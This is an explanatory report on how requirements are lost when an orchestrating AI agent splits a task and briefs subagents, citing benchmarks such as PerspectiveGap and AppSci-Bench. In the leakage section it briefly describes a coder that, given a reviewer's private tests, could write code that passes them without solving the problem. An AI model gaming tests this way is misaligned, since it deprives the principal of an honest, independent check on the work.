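# Which requirements reach the agent that does the work in delegated AI tasks, and which are lost

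## How a request becomes instructions for several agents

In delegation among AI agents, one AI system divides a request into parts and gives them to other AI systems. An agent is a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text, that can use tools such as a web search or a file editor and works in repeated steps until it finishes a task. The principal is the person or organisation whose request starts the work. A requirement is any explicit condition that the principal places on the output or on how the agents do the work, and all the requirements of a task together form its specification.

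The orchestrator is the agent that reads the request, divides the task and instructs the other agents. A producer makes all or part of the output, and a reviewer only checks the producer's work. The producer often never receives the principal's request. It works from a brief, the instructions the orchestrator writes for one agent. If a requirement is missing from the brief and the producer does not come across it elsewhere, the producer can meet it only by habit or luck.

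### Why systems divide tasks

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and a long search or a large set of files soon fills it. With several agents, each has its own window, and they can work at the same time. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product of this kind from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A lead agent plans a search, starts subagents that search in parallel, and combines what they return. This system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from dividing the work, because Anthropic attributes the advantage mainly to the use of more tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes). Systems with several agents used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four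 times as many.

Developers also divide work to separate tools and permissions. In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, a subagent that reviews code can read and search files but has no tool for changing them.

Both companies that publish such guidance advise some restraint in using several agents. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends starting with a single agent, and Anthropic warns that its own design is a poor fit for tasks in which all agents must share the same context. This warning is relevant to requirements such as a word limit or a ban on certain information, which apply to every agent that works on the text.

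### Two arrangements, and what each agent receives

In a chain of stages, each agent finishes a document and passes it to the next. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out digital work, cites MetaGPT, which follows the procedures of a software team. A requirements document guides the design, the design guides the programming, and testing comes last. The other common arrangement is an orchestrator that keeps control, briefs each subagent separately and assembles the results.

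Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, repeat the usual advice that a fixed sequence suits subtasks the developer knows beforehand, while an orchestrator suits tasks whose parts become clear only during the work. Real systems mix the two. Anthropic's research product, for example, runs its searches in parallel and then passes the finished report to a separate agent to add citations.

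What reaches the producer depends on the software as much as on the arrangement. In Anthropic's toolkit a subagent normally starts without the orchestrator's conversation. The orchestrator passes it a single string of text, so any file path, error message or earlier decision that the subagent needs has to stand in that string. A variant, the "fork", copies the whole conversation instead. OpenAI's toolkit has the opposite default for what the company calls a handoff, a transfer of control to a specialist agent: the specialist receives the entire conversation history unless the developer filters it. (In the wider sense that applies from here on, a handoff is any passing of work from one agent to the next through a written message or document.)

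With separate briefs, the orchestrator has the request, the attachments and the conversation with the principal. The producer has its brief, its standing instructions and whatever its tools can open. The reviewer has the draft and the criteria the orchestrator sent with it. If those criteria come from the producer's brief, the reviewer cannot notice a requirement that the brief omits, because that requirement appears nowhere in the reviewer's context.

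Some information is also lost when agents report back to the orchestrator. In one case from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search, an orchestrator told another agent to fetch growth figures from the World Bank's website, but the site's policy on automated visitors blocked the page. No report of the failure reached the orchestrator, which repeated the request and met the same obstacle. The study presents this as the downside of a real benefit, since delegation keeps the orchestrator's context short but only what the agents write down passes between them.

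### A briefing on bus routes

Suppose a council asks an AI system for a 600-word briefing on its bus routes. The briefing must use only the figures in the attached spreadsheet and must not name any drivers, although the spreadsheet lists one beside every service. It must contain a data table with three fields: route, passengers and cost. The council must approve the briefing before publication.

| Requirement | Kind | What a check needs |
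|---|---|---|
| Only the attached figures | Content | The text and the attachment |
| A table with the fields route, passengers and cost | Format | The text |
| No drivers' names | Exclusion | The text and a list of the drivers |
| Approval before publication | Process | A record of who did what, and when |
| 600 words | Condition on the whole | The complete, assembled text |

The kinds matter partly because summaries lose some of them more than others, and partly because they call for different checks. A program can count words and compare field names. Requirements that the principal states this precisely form the contract, the checkable part of the specification. (Even the word limit needs a tolerance before a program can apply it: is 612 words a failure?)

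An output can satisfy its contract and still break requirements that a structural check does not cover. In *DRAFT-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on professional design work, every scored core run earned full marks for the structure of its files. A language model that graded the outputs still flagged at least one violation in 13 of 32 test conditions with a system called Astra and in 5 of 28 with Claude. No independent expert confirmed the flags, so the numbers are not failure rates.

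A briefing that the council approved can be identical, word for word, to one that an agent published on its own initiative, so the text can't show whether approval was given. Xu and colleagues describe a customer-service benchmark, CXBench, that scores process and outcome separately for this reason. A run that reaches the correct final state but skips a required disclosure or consent counts as a false pass. They also separate stages that belong to the delegated work from those that a system adds for convenience. The council's approval is part of the work, but a citation stage is not, because another arrangement that produced an equally well-sourced text would serve the principal just as well.

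If no section of the briefing names a driver, the whole briefing names none, but the briefing can exceed the word limit even when every producer follows its own brief. Two producers that each write 600 words, as their briefs allow, together deliver twice the length the council wanted.

### Four events between the request and the output

For the ban on drivers' names to hold, the orchestrator must first write it into the producer's brief. It must reach the producer as a ban, not a preference, and the producer must follow it. The assembled output must still leave out the names after the orchestrator or an editing agent has joined the parts. Each of these steps can fail while the others succeed, and the remedies differ.

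A requirement is lost when the orchestrator has it but leaves it out of the brief, and models often misjudge which role needs which information. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which AI systems build other AI agents, documents a build where this happened. The orchestrator, running Claude Opus 4.8, was told that the content of each uploaded file would arrive under the field name "file_data", but it left that name out of its brief to the coding subagent. The subagent wrote code that looked for "content", "data" or "b64", so the finished program never read the document it had to review. The build scored 0.37.

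The benchmark sorts such failures by where they began. In a hand-off loss, the orchestrator had the field name but left it out of every call to the subagent. In an implementation error, the subagent had the name but still got the code wrong. In an elicitation gap, the orchestrator never got the information from the stakeholder, so better briefing would not help.

Agents in office workflows show similar omissions. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of agents in separate company roles, lists handoffs that lacked information the next agent needed and handoffs that never took place. In the council's case, the agents could get every paragraph of the briefing right but never submit it to the council for approval.

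Developers try to prevent these losses through the orchestrator's instructions. The guidance in *AppSci-Bench* was general ("Include relevant context"). *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation in work settings, more strictly requires every subagent prompt to be self-contained, though having the rule does not mean that orchestrators follow it. Anthropic developed a fuller list after early problems with short instructions. When the instruction was "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The company now wants each brief to contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. The council's three fields fit under output format, but the ban on names has no obvious place, so an orchestrator could fill in all four headings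 and still omit it.

A requirement can stay visible after it is sent to another agent but no longer restrict anyone. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions that an agent had to satisfy before acting, but that became caveats in the handoff, which the next agent could acknowledge and set aside. For example, "Do not publish before the council approves" might become "the council may wish to look at this before publication".

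The agent that does the work can also fail when its brief is complete. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested a method in which a model first extracts a list of obligations from its material and then writes an answer. Of the requirements that the answers still failed, 83% were in the extracted list, and the model had failed to discover only 14.9%. The paper did not test delegation, but its result suggests that the brief is not to blame for every bad output.

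Assembling the agents' work can break a requirement that each of them met. For example, an editing agent that adds a caption from the original spreadsheet can put a driver's name into a text that had none.

### A simple model of the loss

A formula shows how these events combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real system. Let *t* be the chance that a requirement reaches the producer with its force intact. Let *a* be compliance when the producer has the requirement, and *b* compliance when it does not. Leaving assembly aside, the chance *p* that the output meets the requirement is

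*p* = *t*·*a* + (1 − *t*)·*b*

With *t* = 0.9, *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.2, the chance of meeting one requirement is 0.855 + 0.02 = 0.875. If a specification has ten such requirements and they succeed or fail independently, the chance of meeting all ten (full-specification success) is 0.875 to the tenth power, about 26%. With perfect transmission (*t* = 1), it is 0.95 to the tenth power, about 60%. Losing one requirement in ten on the way to the producer therefore cuts the chance of full-specification success by more than half.

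Losses compound over successive handoffs. If three handoffs each preserve nine requirements in ten, and no later stage recovers what an earlier one dropped, the share of requirements that reaches the last agent, *t*, falls to 0.73. The chance of meeting all ten requirements is then about 5%.

The effect of losing a requirement depends on *b*. Compared with perfect transmission, each requirement's chance of being met falls by (1 − *t*)(*a* − *b*), which is 7.5 percentage points when *b* = 0.2. A producer would probably write the council's briefing in full sentences without being told to, so *b* for that requirement might be 0.9, and the same rate of omission would lower its chance by only half a point. Ten such requirements would all be met about 57% of the time, close to the 60% under perfect transmission. The ban on drivers' names would have a lower *b*, because the names are in the spreadsheet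 and nothing else tells the producer to leave them out. Omitting a tenth of a specification can therefore do almost no harm or quite a lot, depending on which requirements are omitted.

Two studies offer rough counterparts of *a* and *b*. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026), an agent wrote a software specification and then wrote tests from it. When the specification contained the rule that a bug violated, the tests caught the bug in 151 of 275 runs (54.9%). When the rule was missing, they caught it in 34 of 175 (19.4%), by chance or through generic checks for crashes. The rule was present in 61% of runs, so the formula gives 0.61 × 0.549 + 0.39 × 0.194, or about 0.41, which matches the share of all runs that caught the bug. This match follows from arithmetic and is not evidence about causes. Adding the missing rules would raise success to 54.9% only if the bugs that violate them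 were no harder to catch than the others, and the rules an agent overlooks may well be the difficult ones.

The same caution applies to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, where answers met 88.8% of the requirements that the extracted list strongly covered, 48.7% of those it did not cover, and 25.4% of those it contradicted. The last figure rests on few cases, because contradictions made up only 0.49% of the items. Still, it suggests that a distorted requirement may do more harm than a missing one, which the formula does not account for.

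### What the independence assumption hides

Multiplying ten chances assumes that failures are independent. For text written by a single model, this is sometimes nearly true. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models writing tasks with one to twelve simultaneous constraints, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and checked every answer with fixed rules. With eight constraints, the models met an individual constraint about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. The average correlation between failures was 0.067, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that failures always coincide. The remaining correlation came from constraints that depend on the same feature of the output. For example, a wrong number of sentences breaks every constraint that depends on the sentence count.

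Multiplying pooled averages understates how often the models complete whole tasks, because the pool mixes models that met 80% of individual constraints with models that met 16%. Raising 41% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, far below the 5.7% that Vasileva observed. Across all task sizes, Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42.1% of individual constraints and completed 39.4% of whole tasks, so its failures fell mostly in the same answers. Llama 3.1 405B met slightly more individual constraints, 46.4%, but completed only 12.4% of whole tasks. In an earlier abstract of the same work, Vasileva also reported a test on images, where the correlation between failures was 0.89, mostly because a model that misperceived the scene also got everything else wrong.

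In Vasileva's results, average compliance per constraint fell to about 92% of its previous level with each constraint added, so a longer brief raises *t* and may also lower the formula's *a*. The constraints were deliberately awkward, and the effect on ordinary requirements could be much smaller.

Delegation creates further ways for failures to occur together. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, points out that components often share models, data, infrastructure or policy. A single brief is also a shared component, so if the orchestrator forgets to attach the council's list of conditions, all of them are lost at once. The table below keeps *t*, *a* and *b* at their earlier values and changes only the pattern of omissions.

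| How the orchestrator omits requirements | Chance of meeting each one | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Each is missing from one brief in ten, independently | 87.5% | 26% |
| All ten are missing together from one brief in ten | 87.5% | 54% |
| Exactly one of the ten is missing from every brief | 87.5% | 13% |

A study that reports only the average per requirement would give these three systems the same score, although one of them delivers a fully correct briefing four times as often as another. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on reliability, gives limits that hold whether or not failures are independent. The chance of meeting every requirement is at most the chance of meeting the least likely one, and at least 1 minus the sum of the individual failure rates. If each of ten requirements is met 87.5% of the time, the chance of meeting all ten can be anywhere from 0 to 87.5%.

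### Measuring whether a requirement is still there

Researchers measure *t* by comparing the original requirements with what the receiving agent gets. The share they can still find is retention, which some papers call coverage or survival. Researchers usually calculate it in one of two ways.

Text matching searches the brief for the words of the requirement or for a distinctive string. It takes little computation and gives the same answer every time. It works well for the lost field name in *AppSci-Bench*, because the program needs the exact string "file_data". With ordinary language, it produces both false negatives and false positives. A search for "drivers' names" misses the council's ban in a brief with the instruction "do not identify any staff", but finds a match in a brief that has no ban, only the note "drivers' names are in column D".

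The alternative is to ask a judge model whether the brief still contains the requirement. A judge can recognise a paraphrase, but it can also give credit for requirements that are missing. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o as a judge with fixed rules on texts that had to follow several instructions at once. With five instructions, 57.4% of the texts met them all according to the rules, and 81.5% according to the judge. With more instructions, the figures were 21.3% and 65.7%, so the judge's error grew. The study examined finished texts rather than briefs, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the size of the error may not be the same for current judges checking briefs.

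Automatic measures can also be too strict. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, the automatic measure rated 60.8% of requirements as strongly covered, while a human audit put the share at about 65%. Because automatic measures can err in either direction, a retention figure is hard to interpret unless people have checked a sample of the ratings.

Whether a requirement is still binding is harder to measure than whether it is still present. A lenient judge may accept "Avoid drivers' names where possible" because it contains the right words, but it leaves the producer free to print a name. Sun and colleagues therefore kept the underlying permissions fixed, varied only the handoff, and observed what the receiving agent did.

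## How a model decides what each role is told

Before an orchestrator writes a brief, it has to decide which parts of the request each agent needs, because careful wording can't make up for a wrong choice. In the council's case, the writer and the reviewer both need the ban on drivers' names. The reviewer also needs a list of the drivers so it can search the draft for them. The writer doesn't need the list and could copy a name from it. The approval rule should go to whichever agent can publish.

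Choosing what to tell a subagent is a separate task from choosing the subagent. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026), which compares two ways to give agents reusable procedures, notes that delegation fails if the orchestrator picks an unsuitable subagent or gives it too little information. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built this separation into *AOrchestra*, whose orchestrator fills in four fields for every subagent: an instruction, a context, a set of tools and a model. They describe two ways to get the context wrong, "noisy over-sharing" and "harmful omission". Tests of delegation do not always cover what the subagent is told. *MS-Eval*, for example, scores whether an orchestrator delegates at the right moment and to the right kind of subagent, but not the information it passes on.

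### The design of PerspectiveGap

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how a model selects what to tell each role. Each of its 110 scenarios describes a team of two to six agents and supplies 7 to 13 shuffled text fragments. A fragment might contain background, an instruction for one role, a reviewer's criteria or a rule about who writes which file. The model under test acts as the orchestrator and decides which fragments go to which role.

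One fragment in every scenario is a distractor, a passage of advice on writing prompts, such as using consistent tag names. It can help the orchestrator with its task, but no agent in the team needs it. According to Bud Ecosystem's *Dataset Card for PerspectiveGap*, a copy of the original card, the distractors come from only three generic passages, so the results on distractors may depend on those texts.

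The scenarios follow ten arrangements, all built around a loop in which a producer makes something and a reviewer criticises it. The smallest has a coder and a reviewer. Larger ones put a dispatcher in front of two loops, such as one for planning and one for coding. Four of the ten arrangements are variants with several candidates working in parallel. Only ten scenarios are about software and research, and the others cover subjects such as clinical trials, litigation, art authentication and tax audits. No scenario has a deep hierarchy or more than two loops.

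Every model worked in two formats. In the assignment format, it listed the identifiers of the fragments each role should receive. In the writing format, it wrote each role's prompt from the same fragments. The instructions include the principle that an agent's prompt should contain "only the information that agent needs to do its job". The answer key follows this need-only rule strictly, so a role should receive every fragment it needs for its stated job and no others.

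### One scenario by hand

EvalScope is a toolkit for running model tests. Its documentation page *PerspectiveGap Prompt Writing* reproduces a small scenario in which a coder looks for flaws in blockchain software for a contest, and a reviewer judges whether each finding counts. The table lists the seven fragments in shortened form, with the answer key.

| Fragment | Content | Coder | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
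| f1 | Submit each bug to a fresh reviewer, then carry out the steps in the review | Yes | No |
| f2 | Advice on writing clear prompts (the distractor) | No | No |
| f3 | Audit the report | No | Yes |
| f4 | A checklist for a valid report | No | Yes |
| f5 | The purpose of the contest, and an instruction to read its rules | Yes | Yes |
| f6 | Find a vulnerability and write it up | Yes | No |
| f7 | Do not report obvious bugs | Yes | No |

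With two roles and seven fragments, the orchestrator makes 14 decisions, and it should include the fragment in seven of them. Suppose it fails to give f5 to the reviewer, gives the distractor to both roles and gets everything else right. It has then made six correct inclusions, one omission and two leaks.

| Measure | Definition | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict pass | 1 if there are no omissions and no leaks, otherwise 0 | 0 |
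| Required coverage | Correct inclusions as a share of all the inclusions in the key | 6/7, or 86% |
| Boundary precision | Correct inclusions as a share of all the inclusions the orchestrator made | 6/8, or 75% |
| Overall leakage | Number of leaks per scenario, written as a percentage | 200% |
| Net match | Correct inclusions minus leaks minus omissions, divided by the inclusions in the key (never below 0) | 3/7, or 43% |

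Required coverage is the same measure as retention in the previous section, but applied to fragments instead of single requirements. Leakage can exceed 100% because it is a count, not a proportion. Distractor leakage, also 200% here, counts only leaks of the distractor. Strict pass treats omissions and leaks alike, but net match penalises an omission twice as heavily as a leak, because an omission both removes a correct inclusion and adds an error.

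An orchestrator that copied every fragment into both prompts would lose nothing and have 100% coverage, but it would leak seven times and fail. Sun, Ren and colleagues calculated that this strategy passes none of the 110 scenarios. Random assignment and matching fragments to roles by keywords also score zero. The pass rate therefore measures how exactly an orchestrator separates the roles, and assessing lost requirements also requires looking at coverage.

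In the assignment format, a program only has to compare lists to score an answer. In the writing format, the program looks for each fragment's fingerprint, which is the set of words and short phrases that distinguish it from the other fragments in the scenario. A prompt must contain at least 70% of the fingerprint of every fragment its role needs, and less than 30% of any other fragment's. A half-copied fragment therefore counts as an omission if the role needed it, and as a leak otherwise.

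People checked 716 rows of the program's decisions by hand and agreed with 712 of them (99.44%). They judged only whether a prompt contained a fragment, not whether it would serve the agent well. Sun, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the program can penalise a good paraphrase. According to the EvalScope page, the instructions allow "brief connective text" between fragments, so the task is closer to sorting and copying passages than to writing a brief in one's own words.

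### Low pass rates, high coverage

The 33 commercial models completed every scenario in both formats and in two shuffled orders, which gave 14,520 responses. They passed 17.2% on average. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 62.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Terra at 42.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 35.7%. The table shows a selection of the models, and its last row averages the published figures for all 33.

| Model | Pass rate, assigning / writing | Coverage, assigning / writing | Precision, assigning / writing |
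|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.5% / 68.6% | 96.2% / 92.8% | 96.2% / 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.4% / 45.0% | 96.3% / 94.8% | 89.9% / 96.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.3% / 26.8% | 95.8% / 95.4% | 93.4% / 92.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35.0% / 16.4% | 94.4% / 57.6% | 97.5% / 95.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.5% / 2.3% | 93.4% / 95.6% | 91.6% / 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% / 23.6% | 63.8% / 63.9% | 97.1% / 94.2% |
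| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% / 10.0% | 95.3% / 94.2% | 94.3% / 93.3% |
| Mean of 33 models | 18.6% / 15.8% | 84.6% / 80.2% | 85.7% / 90.2% |

Orchestrators' coverage of what agents need was much higher than their 17.2% pass rate. When assigning fragments, the average model included 84.6% of what the roles needed, and the median model 89.9%. Sun, Ren and colleagues single out Claude Opus 4.8 as weak at this task given its strength in coding. Its pass rate in the assignment format was less than a third of GPT-5.5's, but its coverage was only 0.9 points lower. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest coverage but passed only about a quarter of the time, partly because it gave the distractor to about one role per scenario.

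The number of decisions explains much of the difference. The mathematical optimisation scenario has five roles and 13 fragments, which makes 65 decisions, 20 of them inclusions. An orchestrator that got each decision right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 65 right in about 52% of attempts. In the bug-bounty scenario, which has 14 decisions, it would get them all right in about 87%. In the experiment, scenarios with more roles tended to be harder, except those with four roles, which all follow one relatively simple arrangement.

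Sun, Ren and colleagues fit a similar model to their results. If *c* is a model's net match and a scenario contains *n* difficult decisions, they approximate the pass rate *s* by

*s* = ((1 + *c*)/2)^*n*

The fit has a correlation of 0.920 on a logarithmic scale. In the assignment format, GPT-5.5 had a net match of 0.926 and Claude Opus 4.8 had one of 0.854. With an illustrative value of *n* = 20, the formula gives pass rates of 47% and 22%. Moderate differences in partial credit thus become large differences in complete success, as they did for the ten requirements of the council's briefing.

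Gemini 3.1 Pro left out more than a third of what the roles needed, in both formats, and rarely included anything extra. Claude Opus 4.8 left out less than 5%, but its pass rate in the assignment format was slightly lower. A principal who used that pass rate to choose between the two would therefore pick the model that loses more requirements.

### What leaks

In the assignment format, leakage averaged 217.9%, or about 2.2 misplaced fragments per scenario. The distractor accounted for 0.7 of these, so most leaks involved information that belonged to another role. GPT-5.5 leaked about one fragment for every two scenarios (49.1%) and almost never passed on the distractor (2.3%). Claude Fable 5 leaked a little less overall (39.5%), but nearly all of its leaks were the distractor (38.2%).

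The two kinds of leak can have very different consequences. A coder that receives advice about prompt tags only has a little more to read. Sun, Ren and colleagues contrast this with a coder that receives the private tests meant for a reviewer. That coder can write a program that passes the tests without solving the problem, and the principal loses an independent check. Showing the writer's formatting instructions to the council's reviewer would do less harm.

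The *ClawArena-Team* benchmark (2026) applies a comparable rule to permissions. An orchestrator must give each subagent only the tools and folders it needs, partly to limit the damage a misbehaving subagent can do. Limiting damage is also a reason to withhold private tests from a subagent, but hardly a reason to withhold a paragraph of unneeded background.

In a separate test with six models, Sun, Ren and colleagues varied the number of distractors, or pieces of irrelevant material, from zero to three. Leakage rose sharply with the first distractor and reached 122.3% with three. An ordinary request may contain much more material that only the orchestrator needs, such as remarks about earlier drafts, though the experiment did not use text of that kind.

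### Do models know what a role needs but fail to write it?

The two formats are meant to separate two causes of failure. An orchestrator may be unable to identify what a role needs, or it may identify the need but fail to act on it when writing the prompt. This distinction comes from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and believe. *SimpleToM* (2024) tested it on language models with short everyday stories and found a large gap between recognising what a character knows and applying that knowledge. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports that on these stories the small model Llama 3.1 8B recognised characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time.

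PerspectiveGap shows no general gap this large. The average pass rate was 18.6% for assigning fragments and 15.8% for writing prompts. Nineteen models did better at assigning, and 14, including GPT-5.5, did better at writing.

A few models fit the description of knowing but failing to write. GPT-5.4 passed 25.5% of the time when assigning and 2.3% when writing. It added too much to the written prompts, where its distractor leakage rose from 47.3% to 174.5% and its coverage was slightly higher. Claude Sonnet 5 also did much worse at writing, but because its coverage fell from 94.4% to 57.6%, while its precision hardly changed. Either it left out material that it had assigned correctly, or it reworded the material so freely that the program no longer recognised it. Someone would have to read the prompts to find out which.

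The same doubt affects the averages. From assigning to writing, mean coverage fell by about four points and mean precision rose by about the same amount. Models may include less when they write, but paraphrasing would have the same effect, since a reworded fragment is less likely to be counted as an inclusion or a leak. The most direct evidence of a gap between knowing and writing would be a count of the scenarios where a model assigned the fragments correctly but then failed at writing. The pass rates don't provide that count.

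If such a gap were the main problem, making the orchestrator state each role's needs before it writes should help. Sun, Ren and colleagues tested this by having three of the weaker models first list the fragments each agent needed, and why, in notes that did not count toward the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at 2.7%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 1.8% to zero. These baselines differ from the main results, so the comparison holds only within this test. Distractor leakage fell almost to nothing for Gemini but roughly doubled for the other two. In the story test of Saxena and colleagues, by contrast, a reminder of the character's mental state raised Llama's score from 28.9% to 63.2%. The reminder pointed Llama to one mental state, whereas the notes required a list for every role, which would not help if the list was wrong.

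A worked example raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score by 80 percentage points on ten scenarios with two roles and by 30 points on ten with three, but by little or nothing on those with five. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini passed none of the scenarios with or without examples. More computation before answering did not reliably help. GPT-5.5 passed 19 of 30 scenarios at medium effort and 16 at both low and high effort, a difference too small to establish that medium effort is best.

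Agents also have trouble deciding what to share with each other. In *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), they exchange information through public and private channels while keeping some of it confidential. Across six models and four methods, the best combination scored 0.62 on a composite scale. The similarity to GPT-5.5's pass rate is a coincidence.

### Which role loses the background

For one fragment, the shared background, Sun, Ren and colleagues report omissions separately for producers and reviewers. Both roles need this fragment, which corresponds to f5 in the bug-bounty scenario. The figures come from the assignment format and cover 27 models, the number tested in the first round and also listed on the *PerspectiveGap Leaderboard*.

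| Arrangement | Producer lacks background | Reviewer lacks background |
|---|---|---|
| Coder and reviewer | 38.7% | 26.9% |
| The same, with parallel candidates | 12.1% | 32.0% |
| Dispatcher, coder and reviewer | 16.0% | 44.9% |
| The same, with parallel candidates | 13.8% | 36.5% |
| Dispatcher, planning loop and coding loop | 15.2% | 26.3% |
| The same, with parallel candidates | 20.2% | 21.4% |
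| Dispatcher, scientist, coder and reviewer | 16.3% | 22.9% |
| Dispatcher, theory loop and coding loop | 15.2% | 26.1% |
| The same, with parallel candidates | 17.5% | 24.6% |
| Supervisor, PhD student and librarian | 12.6% | 17.3% |

In nine of the ten arrangements, orchestrators left the background out more often for reviewers than for producers. The simple average of the omission rates across all ten was 27.9% for reviewers and 17.8% for producers. Orchestrators may treat the background as part of the producer's task and "audit the report" as a complete instruction for the reviewer, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

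A reviewer without the background is also poorly placed to catch the producer's omissions. For example, a bug-bounty reviewer that lacks f5 has no instruction to read the contest's rules, so it can complete its checklist and approve a report that the organisers would reject.

The exception is the simplest arrangement, where the coder lacked the background in 38.7% of cases, more than twice the producers' average. Adding parallel candidates to the same two roles reduced the figure to 12.1%, so the number of roles doesn't explain the difference. Each arrangement has only 11 scenarios, so the wording of a few may have a large effect.

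The table covers only one fragment, the background. It is not known whether orchestrators also drop word limits, bans or approval steps more often for reviewers, and background may be unusual because it doesn't clearly belong to any one role. The result for producers is still hard to dismiss, because in every arrangement at least 12% of them did not receive context that they needed according to the answer key.

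### The right instruction for the wrong agent

Orchestrators sometimes pass on a requirement intact but give it to an agent that should not have it. In one arrangement, a planning loop writes PLAN.md and a coding loop writes SOLUTION.md. Each file has its own handoff instruction, and the two instructions share most of their words. Orchestrators gave these instructions to an agent that did not own the file 23.7% and 26.6% of the time, and failed to give them to an agent that owned it 7.6% and 9.6% of the time.

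Over-sharing was therefore the more common error here. In the variant with parallel candidates, leak rates fell to 0.7% and 7.6%, but omission rates rose to 9.8% and 17.0%. Retention has to be measured role by role, because if two file owners receive each other's instructions instead of their own, a search of all the briefs together would still find both instructions and show full retention.

Sun, Ren and colleagues also describe errors in the order of events. An orchestrator may put the instruction to read a file inside that file, so the agent reaches the instruction only after opening the file. Another error is to forbid something that would not otherwise have come up, which can put the idea into the agent's context. The council's ban on names does not make this error, because the names are already in the spreadsheet the writer has to use, but an orchestrator needs information about the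 spreadsheet's contents to tell the difference.

### Doubts about the answer key

The need-only rule requires judgement. The five people who wrote the answer keys also checked them, and they did not measure whether outsiders would assign the fragments the same way. Some decisions are easy to defend, such as assigning the instruction "Audit the report you are given" only to the reviewer.

Others are open to dispute. In the bug-bounty scenario, only the coder receives f7, the advice against reporting obvious bugs, although a reviewer could use it to reject obvious reports. In the optimisation scenario, only the coder is told that SOLUTION.md should stay lean. The code reviewer cannot enforce that rule unless its own criteria repeat it. An orchestrator that sent the rule to both agents, as a careful manager might, would fail the whole scenario. Some of the leaks in the results could therefore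 be sensible precautions, and the published averages do not separate these from harmful ones, such as leaking private tests.

Omissions are less ambiguous, since the key lists only what a role needs for its stated job. But no agent carried out any of the prompts, so PerspectiveGap cannot show how often an omission spoils an output. In a running system, a coder without the background might find it in a file, ask the orchestrator for it, or guess correctly, which is the *b* of the earlier formula. Testing whether producers do better with less context would also require experiments that score their output.

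The test makes the orchestrator's job easier in some respects, because the roles are fixed and the prompt already contains the necessary information, divided into labelled fragments. With an ordinary request, an orchestrator must also find the requirements in running text and decide what the roles should be. A more tolerant answer key would probably raise the low pass rates, but the omissions occurred even with this help.

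## What briefs leave out or add in running systems

Unlike PerspectiveGap, some studies let the agents carry out the task, and the records of these runs show three faults. The orchestrator may omit a requirement from every message it sends. It may deliver the requirement too late, after the producer has done the work. It may also alter the request, so that the producer gets a clear instruction for the wrong task. (Losses caused by length limits are a matter for the next section.)

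### An audit of 292 builds

*AppSci-Bench* provides the most exact count of omissions. In its standard set-up, an orchestrator interviews a simulated business user and delegates the programming to a coding subagent. The subagent receives each job through two free-text arguments, "task" and "context". Every call starts a new conversation, but files from earlier calls stay in a shared workspace.

An orchestrator can lose requirements such as business rules, the user's answers and test conditions at this point. Most of these losses are hard to count, because someone has to judge whether a paraphrase keeps the requirement. Lost field names are easier to count, because the code needs the exact string "file_data", and a search of the code and the messages shows whether it got through.

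The benchmark's developers audited all 292 builds that contained code, from seven models. In the three tasks with uploaded files, a build failed the check if its code never mentioned "file_data". In the three tasks with a fixed response format, it failed if the test system rejected at least half of the cases for breaking that format. They then sorted the failures into hand-off losses, elicitation gaps and implementation errors, the three types described earlier.

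Hand-off losses affected 29 builds (9.9%) and accounted for 29 of the 54 contract failures. All 29 concerned the name of the uploaded-file field. The response format failed in 25 builds for other reasons. In 19 of them, the orchestrator never obtained the field names from the user, and in six, the subagent had the names but made an error.

The overall rate includes many builds that could not have lost the field, because four of the seven tasks have no uploaded files. Among the 126 builds that had to read an uploaded file, the rate was 23.0%.

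| Task | Builds with a hand-off loss |
|---|---|
| Compliance review | 24 of 42 |
| Slides | 4 of 42 |
| Customer calls | 1 of 42 |
| The four tasks without uploaded files | 0 of 166 |

The developers attribute the high figure for compliance review to how its specification is written. The specification for customer calls includes an instruction for the orchestrator to decode "file_data" to read the transcript. The one for compliance review has no section on the interface, so the name "file_data" appeared only in the orchestrator's general instructions. Orchestrators may be more likely to pass on a detail when the request connects it to the task. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

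The orchestrators' general guidance on delegation may have contributed, because it included the words "the subagent handles implementation details" and a field name looks like such a detail.

### What the loss cost, and what the audit misses

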